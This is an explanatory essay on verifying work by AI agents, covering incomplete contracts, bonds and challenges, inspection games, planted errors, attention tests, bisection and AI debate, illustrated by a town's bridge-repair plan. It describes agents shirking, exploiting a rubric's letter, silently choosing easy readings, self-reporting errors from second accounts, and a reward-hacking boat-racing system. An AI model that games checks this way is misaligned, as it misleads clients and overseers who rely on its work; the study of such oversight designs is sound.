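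Welfare neutrality probably fails for a solver with a bond. Suppose the plan is finished and all that remains is to decide who gets the agent's $10,000 bond. The town and the agent each want the money whether the plan is careful or careless. Because their preferences don't depend on the plan's quality, no game of claims between them can reveal it. But the contract has to treat careful and careless plans differently, or the agent has no reason to be careful. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge this exception for the standard model in which one person hires another and pays according to results. So their theorem doesn't remove the need for a judge with independent evidence about the plan.

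The forecasting condition is also hard to accept for open-ended work. A town that never imagined an agent would demolish its bridges has not estimated how bad that would be. Tirole (1999), a survey of the field, discusses the tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they find complete contracts too costly to write.

In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore replied to the criticism with a model intended to make the theory rigorous. Maskin and Tirole cite the model as a case in which the best possible contract is no contract at all. Maskin still objected to the theory's foundations in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (2002), but he called its conceptual achievements valuable. Neither side denies that real contracts have gaps.

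### From contracts to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to AI systems. They compare a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training. Reward functions have gaps because developers can't think of every case, covering more cases costs money, and developers don't know how to express some of the things they value as a reward. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system kept circling to hit targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

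They add that contracts between people work anyway, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker carrying boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if her contract covers only boxes, because she expects to lose money or reputation if she breaks the vase. She can also expect nobody to make her finish the job if her employer locks her out. They conjecture that AI systems will likewise need to predict which actions a community would penalize.

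This argument relies on analogy and includes no experiment. The analogy seems closer for an AI agent with a client than for a system in training, since the agent has a brief and a bond to lose. But the worker can predict a judge's ruling partly because both grew up with similar customs. An experiment would have to measure how well an AI agent predicts such rulings.

Shi and Joo say this work left open how to put sensitivity to norms into practice. Their protocol is meant to do so through the threat of a challenge, which gives the solver a financial reason to anticipate what a judge will require.

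### The case for waiting

People sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose, and one reason Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list is that a judge will have better information later. A judge who has the finished bridge plan needs to consider only that plan and the objection to it, not the thousands of other plans the agent might have written.

Waiting also saves the cost of drafting terms for situations that never arise. Suppose there are 50 possible disputes about the brief, each with a 2 percent chance of happening. If a lawyer charges $200 to prevent each one, the town pays $10,000. If the town waits, it will face one dispute on average. A ruling costs $2,000, so waiting saves an average of $8,000.

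The judge of the bridge plan may not learn much by waiting, however, because the challenge window closes years before any cracks appear.

The saving also depends on how often the same terms apply. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares legal rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, with standards, whose content a court settles afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow assumes that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more for people to interpret and for judges to apply. People are also more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A rule therefore becomes more attractive the more often people have to use it.

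If ten towns use the same brief, drafting still costs $10,000, but waiting leads to about ten rulings, which cost $20,000. Every solver also has to work out what the unclear terms require, even if nobody challenges their work. If this adds $500 per task, waiting costs $2,500 per task, and careful drafting pays for itself after four tasks.

A rule can be short. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how much detail a law has separately from when someone supplies it. For example, "No bridge may close for more than 14 days" has little detail, but all of it is settled in advance. A judge's 20-page ruling on what "a minimum" means is detailed and comes late.

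### What the solver risks

An agent will find it hard to price a bond if it doesn't know the standard it will be judged by. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a judge will read the brief in a way that makes a careful plan fail, it expects to lose $2,000 of a $10,000 bond and has to add at least that to its fee. If it can't estimate the chance, it may turn down the job. Shi and Joo suggest that bonds can reflect "task ambiguity and risk". But doubling the bond on an ambiguous task also doubles what a careful agent expects to lose because of the wording. If agents can raise their fees to match, the client pays for the vague brief and has a reason to write a clearer one.

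Setting the standard after the work is done also makes favouritism easier, because a judge who chooses between two readings of the standard then knows who will gain from each. She can help a friend without saying anything false, and if both readings are defensible, the ruling alone won't prove that she did.

The client can change its goal too. A town whose road budget has shrunk might claim that it always wanted footbridges in the plan and use the omission to avoid paying. The agent has already done the work, so it has as little bargaining power as a supplier who has already adapted a machine.

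Even without bad faith, people resent terms they learn about late, as traders in the Strategy bitcoin market did. *Hart on Ex-Post Governance* (2006), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, describes Hart's later argument that fixing terms at the start, at competitive market prices, prevents this resentment. The post adds that the argument still seems to depend on performance the parties can see but can't prove.

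### The governance envelope

Shi and Joo propose handling unclear tasks with a "governance envelope", a public document for each deployment of their protocol. It limits tasks to those the judges can assess, sets a minimum for the diversity of judges, and defines shared standards for resolving ambiguity. Those standards could cover how to interpret a client's intent, whether the spirit or the letter prevails when constraints conflict, and how to keep precedents consistent. Shi and Joo don't provide a sample envelope, so nobody can yet test how much ambiguity one would remove.

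The envelope restores some of the advance clarity that the protocol was supposed to do without. This concession is reasonable because a platform can write one set of reading rules for thousands of tasks, which on Kaplow's premises justifies putting a lot of effort into them. Shi and Joo's argument also needs this clarity, because they assume that someone can detect and demonstrate any incorrect result. Until "incorrect" has a settled meaning, a challenger can only predict what the judge will decide.

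Most of their examples avoid this difficulty. In the open-source software example, the code has to satisfy "an explicit verification script". The clearest exception is a task in which one agent selects software tools for another. A challenger can object that options are missing or that the selection doesn't fit the stated task well, and the judge has to decide how many omissions are too many.

Precedent helps with tasks that recur. Once a judge has ruled that "bridges" includes footbridges, later agents can read the ruling and plan accordingly. The first agent still loses its bond over a question that nobody had answered. A judge could return the first bond and apply the new reading only to later tasks, but unless someone else paid the challenger, people would have little reason to raise new questions.

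A platform could also publish a rule that judges read unclear words against the client who chose them. This would discourage clients from changing the standard afterward, but it would reward agents for not pointing out unclear wording. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party who knows about a gap may not mention it, because doing so would give away an advantage. An agent that noticed "bridges" was unclear could choose the easier reading and say nothing, unless the rules also required it to ask.

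Judging by the letter makes rulings easier to predict but also easier to exploit, since demolishing two bridges can literally reduce closures. A judge who follows the spirit would reject that plan, but she also has more freedom to reject plans she merely dislikes.

### The footbridge under each approach

Suppose the town had defined "bridges" beforehand as every structure in its inspection register. If the footbridge is in the register, the resident only has to point to the entry, and the agent loses. If the town had instead defined bridges as "structures that carry vehicles", the resident would lose her bond and the town would still have no plan for the footbridge. Everyone could have predicted either ruling, but that is of little use to someone who wanted the footbridge repaired.

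If the town leaves the word undefined, the judge has to choose a reading. A footbridge is a bridge in ordinary English, so a literal reading of the brief supports the resident. The brief's purpose could support either side. The agent can argue that the town wanted to keep traffic moving, and the resident can reply that closing a footbridge also forces people to detour. A judge would probably look at the town's previous plan and the files it gave the agent. If both covered the footbridge, the agent should have included it or asked.

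The judge must also decide how heavily to penalize the omission. Adding one footbridge might take the agent an hour. In Shi and Joo's protocol, the judge can't order a correction. If the agent sees a 50 percent chance of an adverse ruling that takes its whole $10,000 bond, it expects to lose $5,000. If an adverse ruling instead required it to pay $500 and correct the plan, it would expect to lose $250 plus half an hour's work.

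Asking the town what it meant by "bridges" before the work began would have taken less effort than any ruling. In Shi and Joo's protocol, solvers submit a proposed strategy along with their bond, and the agent could state there that it takes "bridges" to mean vehicle bridges. But the protocol may select the first agent that posts a sufficient bond, or pick one at random, so the town might not read the strategy until it was too late. Requiring the town to approve the strategy first would fix this for ambiguities the agent had noticed.

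### What a longer rubric can do

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. The town's rubric could define a closure as any day on which people can't cross for more than four hours, set a minimum width for culverts, and require every load rating to match the latest inspection report. A challenger could then quote the criterion the plan violates, and the judge would only have to check the plan against it. Engineers who have written such plans before could add many special cases the town would have missed.

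But nobody can list errors they haven't imagined, and the solver reads the rubric too. If a line forbids closures of more than 14 days, the agent can split a 28-day repair into two closures with a day between them. The town can add a line forbidding this, but only after someone has thought of the trick. Rubrics for training AI models can have the same weakness.

Other errors come from how the parts fit together. Each bridge's schedule might satisfy every line while the whole plan closes both river crossings in the same month. The town could forbid that combination, but 40 bridges form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, most of them harmless.

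Adding lines to the list can even make the work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about jobs in which only some of the work is measurable. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, an agent that can lose its bond over a wrong load rating, but not over putting repairs in a poor order, will check the ratings repeatedly and give little thought to the order. A longer list also gives people more to dispute and the judge more chances to make a mistake.

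The town could add a general clause against any serious defect that a competent engineer would recognize. This would cover the demolished bridges and the split closures without naming them. The agent can't be sure how a judge will apply such a clause, so the town might put the whole bond at risk under the specific lines but only a tenth of it under the general clause. The agent would then risk the least on errors the town failed to foresee, some of which could be the most expensive.

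## Bonds, challenges and the condition for catching errors

A clause against serious defects protects the town only if somebody looks for them. *Horus* (Shi and Joo, 2025), an early version of the paper now called *Operator*, relies on money to get people to look. It describes correctness as "an emergent property of systems where exposing error is cheaper than committing it". After several revisions, the paper still reports no experiment, so the case for the protocol rests on its equations.

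### From task to final ruling

A client publishes a task, which consists of constraints, an intent and data. For the bridge plan, the constraints might be the town's annual budget and the five-year period. The intent is to minimize closures, and the data are the inspection reports and traffic counts. Solvers compete for the job, and the winner deposits a bond.

The solver returns a result, made up of an output and evidence. Here the output is the plan, and the evidence could be the load calculations and a reference to the inspection report behind each figure. Good evidence makes the plan easier to check, although the solver chooses what to include.

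Anyone can dispute the result, as in other challenge processes. The judge looks at the task, the result and the objection, then rules for one side.

Someone who thinks the judge was wrong can also contest the ruling by staking money against it, and a judge whose ruling is overturned loses money too. Shi and Joo call this a "recursive verification game" because each appeal has the same form as the original dispute. The game ends when a ruling stands.

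### The falsification condition

A challenger has to decide whether a plan is worth checking. Let F be the cost of a challenge, B the bond she wins if she is right, and P<sub>e</sub> the probability that the plan contains an error. She spends F in any case and wins B with probability P<sub>e</sub>, so her expected profit is:

P<sub>e</sub> × B − F

This is positive when B is greater than F / P<sub>e</sub>, which is Shi and Joo's falsification condition. If the bridge plan costs $500 to check and 5 percent of such plans contain an error, the bond must exceed $500 / 0.05, or $10,000. With a bond of $20,000, she would make $500 per plan on average.

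The equation describes the decision to start looking, so F has to include the hours a resident spends on plans that turn out to be fine. Once she has seen that the inspection report gives 18 tonnes and the plan gives 28, the search is done, and she will probably file the challenge even if the bond is small. Other people find errors without searching, like the resident who crosses the footbridge every morning.

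Polymarket shows how cheap checking has to be when rewards are small. A successful disputer there typically receives $375, and people disputed 1.0 percent of the proposed answers in Nechepurenko's records. If those disputes were all justified and caught every wrong answer, someone who checked answers at random would earn about $3.75 per answer checked, which would cover the cost of looking up a football score but not of reading a bridge plan.

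Open-ended work can make F very large. The retired engineer who objects to the order of the repairs might need a $30,000 traffic study to prove her case. If one such study in 20 revealed an error, the bond would have to exceed $600,000. Shi and Joo would exclude such cases by admitting only "tractably falsifiable" tasks. But a platform can't easily apply that test to a whole plan, because the same plan can contain a wrong load rating, which a resident can prove in minutes, and a poor order of repairs, which takes months to demonstrate.

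The condition also applies to appeals. If reviewing a ruling costs $500 and judges are wrong 2 percent of the time, the judge must have more than $25,000 at stake to attract reviewers, which is more than twice the bond on the plan.

### What the solver gains by cheating

The condition doesn't include what the solver gains from bad work. Suppose checking costs $500 and 10 percent of plans contain an error. A bond of $6,000 then satisfies the condition. But if the solver can save $8,000 by making up its cost estimates, it comes out $2,000 ahead even if it loses the bond. Losing its fee as well might deter it, but the condition doesn't include the fee either.

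To deter cheating, the bond must exceed what the agent saves by cheating divided by the probability of getting caught. Shi and Joo use P<sub>e</sub> for both this probability and the probability of an error, but the two can differ greatly. If 5 percent of plans are bad and residents inspect 20 percent of all plans, a bad plan has a 20 percent chance of getting caught. Deterring an agent that would save $2,000 by cheating then requires a bond of more than $10,000. Mistakenly using the 5 percent error rate would give $40,000.

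When residents inspect more plans, agents tend to take more care, so there are fewer errors to find. At an error rate of 1 percent, a check that costs $500 requires a bond of more than $50,000, and at 0.1 percent it requires more than $500,000. If all work is correct, which is what the condition is supposed to bring about, no bond is large enough to meet it.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose the agent posts a bond of $10,000 and can save $2,000 by shirking (guessing instead of reading the inspection reports). A resident can inspect the plan for $500. If she inspects a bad plan, she always finds the error and receives the whole bond, but the agent keeps the $2,000 it saved. The table gives each side's gain or loss compared with a careful plan that nobody inspects.

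| | Resident inspects | Resident doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is careful | Agent $0, resident −$500 | Agent $0, resident $0 |
| Agent shirks | Agent −$8,000, resident +$9,500 | Agent +$2,000, resident $0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent is always careful, the resident loses $500 on every inspection, so the resident stops inspecting. The agent can then gain $2,000 by shirking. But if the agent always shirks, the resident gains $9,500 by inspecting, and the agent does better to be careful again.

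The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent between its options. If the resident inspects a share q of plans, shirking earns the agent an extra 2,000 − 10,000q dollars on average, which is zero when q is 20 percent. If the agent shirks on a share p of plans, inspecting earns the resident 10,000p − 500 dollars, which is zero when p is 5 percent. She can't tell beforehand which plans are bad, so she misses 80 percent of the bad ones. Bad plans that the town accepts therefore make up 4 percent of all plans.

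A larger bond changes these shares as follows:

| Bond | Plans inspected | Bad plans | Bad plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| $10,000 | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| $20,000 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| $100,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.49% |

Raising the bond from $10,000 to $100,000 cuts both bad plans and inspections by 90%. Bad plans never disappear entirely, because residents would then have nothing to gain from inspecting. Between $2,000 and $4,000, a larger bond increases the share of bad plans that the town accepts, because the drop in inspections outweighs the drop in bad plans.

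Shi and Joo claim that honesty strictly dominates under their condition, meaning it is the solver's best choice whatever anyone else does. But in the inspection game, the agent earns $2,000 more by shirking whenever nobody inspects. In their abstract, they make the weaker claim that correctness is the Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. This also fails in the inspection game, because if the agent is always careful, the resident has a reason to stop inspecting.

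The condition works better for errors that solvers can't avoid. Suppose that even careful agents produce a bad plan 6 percent of the time. An inspection then earns $600 on average and costs $500, so residents inspect every plan and shirking no longer pays. The agent would have to raise its fee by the $600 it expects to lose. If agents later improve and the error rate falls to 1 percent, an inspection earns $100 on average, and the same bond no longer gives anyone a reason to inspect careful work.

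#### The same game on rollups

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, solve a similar game for rollups. They work at Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. In their model, an asserter makes a claim about the result of a computation and a checker decides whether to verify it. The probability that a false claim gets through is:

CR / ((R + L)(R + U))

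Here C is the cost of checking, R is the asserter's bond, L is what the checker loses if a false claim gets through, and U is what the asserter can steal. In the paper's example, checking costs $1, the bond is $1 million, the checker's loss is $100,000 and the possible theft is $1 billion. These values give a probability of about one in a billion for each claim.

By the same formula, a bond of $100 million gives exactly the same probability of failure. The larger bond makes false claims about 90 times rarer, but it also raises the chance that nobody checks a given claim from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. The probability of failure is highest at a bond of $10 million and falls as the bond gets smaller or larger. The bond has little effect here because the possible theft is so large compared with the cost of checking.

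Adding checkers doesn't help either. With 12 checkers instead of one, the chance that somebody checks stays the same, but false claims become nearly six times as frequent. Checkers share the reward when several find the same error, so errors must be more common for checking to be worthwhile. This effect is small for the bridge plan because few people inspect any given plan. With ten residents instead of one, the share of bad plans rises from 5 to about 5.5 percent.

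Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than this, because some participants are altruistic or care about their reputation. An AI agent's operator might also lose future clients over a bad plan. But the bridge example assumes that an inspection always finds the error, which is optimistic for a long plan.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) allows the checker to challenge a claim without checking it first. In the worked example, the gain from cheating is 24 times the bond and the cost of checking is 1/24 of the bond. Landis calculates an equilibrium in which only about 70 percent of claims are honest, but this calculation seems to be mistaken. With those numbers, challenging without checking loses money on average, so a rational checker would stop doing it. The same payoffs then give an equilibrium in which about 92 percent of claims are honest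 and the checker checks 96 percent of all claims. Some claims are false in either case, so Landis's main conclusion still holds.

### What one fault should cost

The agent can choose from about 10<sup>28</sup> schedules, but the judge still has to rule for one side. If the agent forfeits its whole bond whenever it loses a dispute, it loses the same amount for one wrong load rating as for closing both river crossings at once.

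This makes long work very risky for careful solvers. An agent that gets each bridge right 99 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of making at least one mistake among 40 bridges. If challengers find every mistake, the agent loses an average of $3,300 of its $10,000 bond. In a plan for 400 bridges, the chance of at least one mistake is 98 percent.

The town could instead take a fortieth of the bond, or $250, for each bridge the agent gets wrong. The careful agent would then lose only $100 on average. An agent that guesses saves $50 per bridge and, if residents inspect a fifth of the plans, loses an average of $50 per bridge in penalties, so any penalty above $250 would deter guessing.

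But smaller penalties leave less money for challengers. A full inspection of the careful agent's plan costs $500 and finds an average of 0.4 errors, which are worth $100. A resident could check a single bridge for $12.50, but a ruling doesn't get cheaper when the stakes are smaller. If the judge charges $2,000, the town would spend that much to decide who gets $250. Challengers could reduce this problem by combining all the errors they find into a single dispute.

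A penalty per wrong entry also doesn't reflect how serious a fault is. A wrong load rating hardly matters on a bridge that trucks never use, but on a freight route it could cause a collapse. If the plan closes both river crossings in the same summer, every entry can still be correct, and the penalty would then be zero.

A penalty based on harm would fit these cases better, but the judge would have to estimate the harm in dollars. Two judges who agree that a figure is wrong may still disagree about whether it caused $500 or $5,000 of damage. Fixed penalty bands would be a reasonable compromise. For example, the agent could lose 5 percent of the bond for a slip it can correct within an hour, 25 percent for an error that changes the schedule, and all of it for a dangerous error or invented evidence. The two sides would then argue about which of the three bands applies instead of an exact amount.

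The agent can profit from fraud if the town keeps the penalty for a slip low but pays challengers more than that. If a slip costs the agent $250 and the town pays $500 to whoever finds it, the agent can insert a mistake, report it from another account and make $250.

Even a reward equal to the penalty is risky, since an agent that reports its own bad work from a second account gets its whole bond back. Most designs therefore pay challengers only part of what the solver loses. On UMA, a successful disputer gets half of the proposer's bond. Landis assumes the same share for rollups, where the system destroys the rest. In the inspection game, a resident who receives only half of the $10,000 bond breaks even when 10 percent of plans are bad. The share of bad plans that the town accepts then doubles to 8 percent.

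### Paying people to look for rare errors

When errors are rare, the reward for catching them doesn't cover the cost of checking. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2015 paper by Luu and others. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), the dilemma caused a split in the Bitcoin blockchain in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

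*Operator*'s challengers are in this position, since they earn money only by finding errors. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) concludes that checkers are guaranteed to be present only if they are rewarded for checking, or penalized for not checking, whether or not anyone finds an error. But such a reward may go to a checker who reports no errors without having looked.

#### Random audits

The town could pay an engineer to inspect slightly more than a fifth of all plans, chosen at random. An agent that cares only about money would then always be careful. At $500 each, the inspections would cost the town an average of about $100 per plan submitted.

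In the inspection game, residents also spend an average of $100 per plan, but 5 percent of the plans are bad. They recover their costs from slashed bonds, so they can keep inspecting only if some plans are bad, whereas the town pays the engineer even if she finds nothing. But after several years without an error, the council might be tempted to cut the audits to save money. A smart contract that holds the money and picks the plans at random would make the audits harder to cut.

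Audits must be frequent when solvers can gain much more than their bond. Landis considers a cheat who keeps the gain only if nobody checks, and finds that the audit rate must exceed z / (z + s) to deter cheating, where z is the gain and s is the bond. If the gain is 24 times the bond, the system has to audit more than 96 percent of claims, which saves little work over checking them all. The bridge agent can save only a fifth of its bond by shirking, so audits suit the town much better than they suit a rollup that holds a billion dollars.

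#### Planted errors

Truebit proposed requiring solvers to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, so that there would always be errors to find. Anyone who caught one of these deliberate errors would win a jackpot.

The solver prepares a correct and an incorrect answer and publishes a hash of each. A random number determines which one the solver presents. This number combines a secret the solver committed to earlier with data from the next block, so neither the client nor the solver can predict it. Challengers don't learn whether the error was planted until the deadline for challenges has passed. The client still gets the correct answer in the end.

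The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find no error. If a check costs $500 and one task in a thousand contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least $500,000. Truebit caps jackpots at a third of its fund, so the fund would need $1.5 million. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would have to pay a verification tax of 500 to 5,000 percent of the task's cost, or an extra $500 to $5,000 for a $100 computation.

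Planting errors more often would allow smaller jackpots but wouldn't make checking cheaper. With an error planted in every 20th bridge plan, the jackpot could fall to $10,000, which still averages $500 per plan. That is the same as paying one person to inspect every plan and five times the cost of the random audits. Compared with the audits, the extra money pays for inspecting every plan instead of a fifth of them, and for some evidence that the checkers are paying attention.

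People can also try to exploit the jackpots. If the solver's deposit were 10 ETH and the expected jackpot 1,000 ETH, a solver could submit a wrong answer, challenge it from another account and expect to gain 990 ETH. Truebit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. To stop people from reporting the same error under many names, it pays each of k challengers only J / 2<sup>k−1</sup>, where J is the jackpot for a single challenger. Someone who reports from three accounts gets three-quarters of what one account would earn.

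*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018), co-written by one of Truebit's designers, criticizes these payments for being unpredictable. Checkers can't easily tell whether taking part will be profitable, and they have a reason to form pools that share the jackpots. If members of a pool stop challenging one another, a wrong answer from one of them may go unnoticed.

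Koch and Reitwießner propose paying at least two randomly chosen solvers to do the same task and opening a dispute if their answers differ. If an attacker controls a sixth of the solver accounts, the chance that it controls both chosen solvers is at most 2.8 percent. With three solvers, the chance that it controls all of them is below 0.5 percent. The client has to pay every solver, and each solver must prove that it did the computation independently. Koch and Reitwießner acknowledge that only experience could show which of the two designs works better.

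This comparison works only if there is one correct answer. Two careful agents would almost certainly write different bridge plans, so a difference between the plans isn't evidence of an error. The town could compare the load ratings in the two plans, but not the order of the repairs.

Planted errors are also harder to use in open-ended work. A Truebit solver can plant any wrong answer because challengers see only its hash, while the bridge agent has to hide a mistake in a document that people will read. Changing an 18 to a 28 is easy, but planting a subtly bad order of repairs takes an expert, who also has to be sure that the order is bad. If most planted errors are wrong numbers, challengers will learn to check the numbers and skip the rest.

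Landis points out that somebody also has to pay for the bonds lost on planted mistakes. If only a few known participants plant mistakes, checkers may look only at those participants' work. As an alternative, Landis suggests hiding "Easter eggs", small rewards that someone can find only by checking properly. Their average value has to be at least the cost of the search.

#### Tests of attention

Another approach is to test whether checkers are doing their job. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes such a test for rollup validators. The proposer combines two codes into one that summarizes the state of the system, and publishes only the combined code. From time to time, the contract picks a validator at random, who must supply the two original codes. A validator who has processed the transactions knows them, and one who fails to answer loses money.

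In Lee's model, a validator does better by staying attentive if doing so costs no more than the chance of a test times the penalty for failing it. Lee assumes a cost of $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten validators and a penalty of about $500, the contract has to run a test in only 0.28 percent of periods, or about once every two and a half days. Each validator then faces a test every 25 days on average. Lee gives 75 days, but that figure appears to be based on a cost of $200 a month.

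Mamageishvili and Felten suggest paying validators who pass such tests. The tests can be rare if each payment is large, and the average payment then comes close to the cost of checking. With ten checkers at $500 each, the town would pay about $5,000 per plan.

Passing a test doesn't prove that the checker did the work alone. In *Proof of Diligence* (2024), "watchtowers" earn rewards by submitting proofs that they have executed a rollup's transactions. Anchuri and colleagues point out that a watchtower could copy the code it needs from another one and still produce a valid proof. *Proof of Diligence* discourages watchtowers from colluding in this way by rewarding whistleblowers, but that doesn't deter a single operator who does the work once and claims rewards under several names.

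Anchuri and colleagues calculate how many independent operators a reward can support. If running a node costs c and each extra identity costs d, the number of operators can't exceed 1 + 2d / c, unless the total reward shrinks when too many identities join. To support ten operators, the cost of an extra identity would have to be at least 4.5 times the cost of running a node. If identities are cheaper than that, an existing operator can capture more of the reward by registering extra identities than a newcomer can by setting up a node.

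They applied this to Arbitrum One, where an extra identity costs about 91 cents an hour under a mechanism called TRACE. At that cost, the reward supports at most two independent operators. Requiring the proof to cover 16 times as much data raises the limit to 29, mostly because each identity then costs more. If the total reward instead shrinks once the number of identities passes a threshold, it supports 30 operators at the original cost.

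The town would have the same problem if it paid $500 for every report on a plan, since one engineer could read the plan once and submit five reports under different names. The town could ask for identification, but that is harder in a system that lets anonymous strangers take part.

A good attention test for a bridge plan would also be hard to write. The town could ask a checker what load rating the plan gives for bridge 17, but she could answer by finding the number in the plan, without comparing it with the inspection report. Asking about the report as well would test the comparison, but no short question could establish that she had thought carefully about the order of the repairs.

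#### Comparing checkers' reports

When nobody knows the right answer, peer prediction bases each checker's payment on how her report compares with another checker's. *It Takes Two* (2024) designs such a mechanism for blockchains and presents a theoretical argument that it gives every checker a reason to verify honestly, even if the checkers' observations are sometimes wrong.

Paying two checkers whenever they agree doesn't work. If 95 percent of plans are fine, a checker who always reports "no error" without reading anything will agree with a careful colleague 95 percent of the time. The town could instead pay only when both report the same error. If careful checkers always find the errors in the other 5 percent of plans, the payment must be at least $10,000 for them to earn an average of $500 each per plan they read.

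Even then, if two checkers both report "no error" without reading, neither gains by starting to read, because the other won't report an error for her to match. A workable mechanism has to make such agreement unprofitable. The required payment also grows as errors become rarer, just as the bond does under Shi and Joo's condition.

Two checkers could agree that a load rating in the bridge plan is wrong, because both can look it up. When judging the order of the repairs, each would do best to report what she expects the other to say, as UMA's voters do when a question's wording is unclear.

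## Narrowing a large disagreement to one the judge can check

An engineer may read a long plan if she is paid to, but a judge still has to rule on what she finds and may lack the time or training to review the whole plan. One solution is to make the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the judge can then check. Computer scientists developed this method for computations, and AI safety researchers have tried to extend it to arguments in ordinary language.

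### Finding the disputed step

Suppose two accountants add up the same million invoices and arrive at different totals. Each has recorded the running total after every invoice. The judge asks both for their total after invoice 500,000. If the figures differ, the accountants diverged in the first half, and if they match, in the second. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on.

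Each question halves the number of invoices left, so 20 questions are enough to narrow a million invoices to one (2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million), and 30 are enough for a billion. Both accountants agree that the total was $81,450 before the remaining invoice, which is for $250, but one has $81,700 afterwards and the other has $81,720. The judge only has to add $250 to $81,450.

This search is called bisection. In refereed computation, a client with a weak computer gives the same program to several providers with stronger ones and uses bisection to settle any difference between their results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Canetti and others published in 2013, in which the contents of the computer's memory after each step take the place of the running total. As Allen and colleagues explain, each party commits to its whole record before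 the questions begin, so neither can rewrite it during the search. Rollups also use bisection to settle disputes.

The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them are wrong, the referee exposes every provider but one and accepts that one's wrong answer. A careless challenger can cause a similar failure. If the solver made a mistake at invoice 700,000 and the challenger made one at invoice 300,000, their records first differ at 300,000, where the solver is right, so the challenger loses and the solver's wrong total stands.

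In *Refereed Learning* (2025), the judge consults a trusted source only once, at the first question on which the two sides disagree, and from then on accepts only the answers of the side that was right. A town could ask two firms for the load ratings of all 40 bridges and pay for only one expensive physical test. But the method assumes that one side always answers correctly. If an honest firm misread a report and got the first disputed bridge wrong, the town would have to accept the other firm's ratings for all the remaining bridges, even if they were false.

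Bisection takes many rounds because the judge sees only a little of each record at a time. If the solver can write out every step, the challenger can point directly to the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyzes this method, called cross-examination, for circuits made of simple logic gates. The solver writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. In a circuit with a million gates, the solver has to write down a million values, but the judge needs only about 23 bits, three for the gate's inputs and output and about 20 to identify the gate.

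Cross-examination suits the town's residents better than bisection does. Bisection required each accountant to have a complete record to compare with the other's, but a resident who recognizes one wrong entry can use cross-examination without a plan of her own.

### When honest results differ slightly

Refereed computation requires honest results to match exactly, but honest runs of the same AI model can differ because chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

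Arun and colleagues deal with this by making every chip do the additions in the same order. Correct results then match exactly, so the referee can search the steps of a model's training for the first difference, then search the operations within that step. The referee runs only the operation where the results first differ, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. Their software slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30 percent and a small language model by around 60 percent.

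The providers can save their work at 20 points during training instead of after every step. In a dispute, they repeat only the disputed stretch, save their work at 20 points within it, and so on, so each provider repeats less than 6 percent of the training. The client still pays at least two providers for the same work, but Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of running the program once. A cryptographic proof that needs no second provider would cost at least 10,000 times as much.

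In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) allow results to differ between chips, within a tolerance set for each operation. They ran several models on four types of chip, measured how far the results of each operation diverged, and set the tolerances at three times the largest differences they saw. A challenger disputes a result only if it falls outside these tolerances. The search then works as before, except that the challenger looks for the first section of the model where the difference is too large. The search takes about 11 rounds when each round splits the model in two, and about three when each round splits it into 12 parts.

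There are two ways to settle the last operation. The referee can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause and check the result against that limit, which requires no trust in anyone. But for language models, this limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the one measured in practice. If the result passes the referee's check, the challenger can ask a committee to run the operation and vote on whether the result is within the measured limits. This detects more wrong results, but only if most committee members are honest.

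Tolerances also give a dishonest solver room to cheat, because many small, allowed deviations could add up to a different answer. Yao and colleagues tested this by searching for combinations of tiny changes that would alter a model's output. They never succeeded within the measured limits, even after tripling them. Within the calculated limits, up to 2.4 percent of their attempts on one language model succeeded. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs gave no grounds for a dispute, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3 percent. These results are good, although a cleverer attack might do better.

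### Replacing the referee with human judgment

Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, narrows arguments in the same way. One AI system makes a claim and supports it with subclaims. The other attacks one subclaim, the first supports it with further subclaims, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. If every claim rests on two subclaims, 20 rounds lead to one of about a million possible endpoints, and the judge sees only that one.

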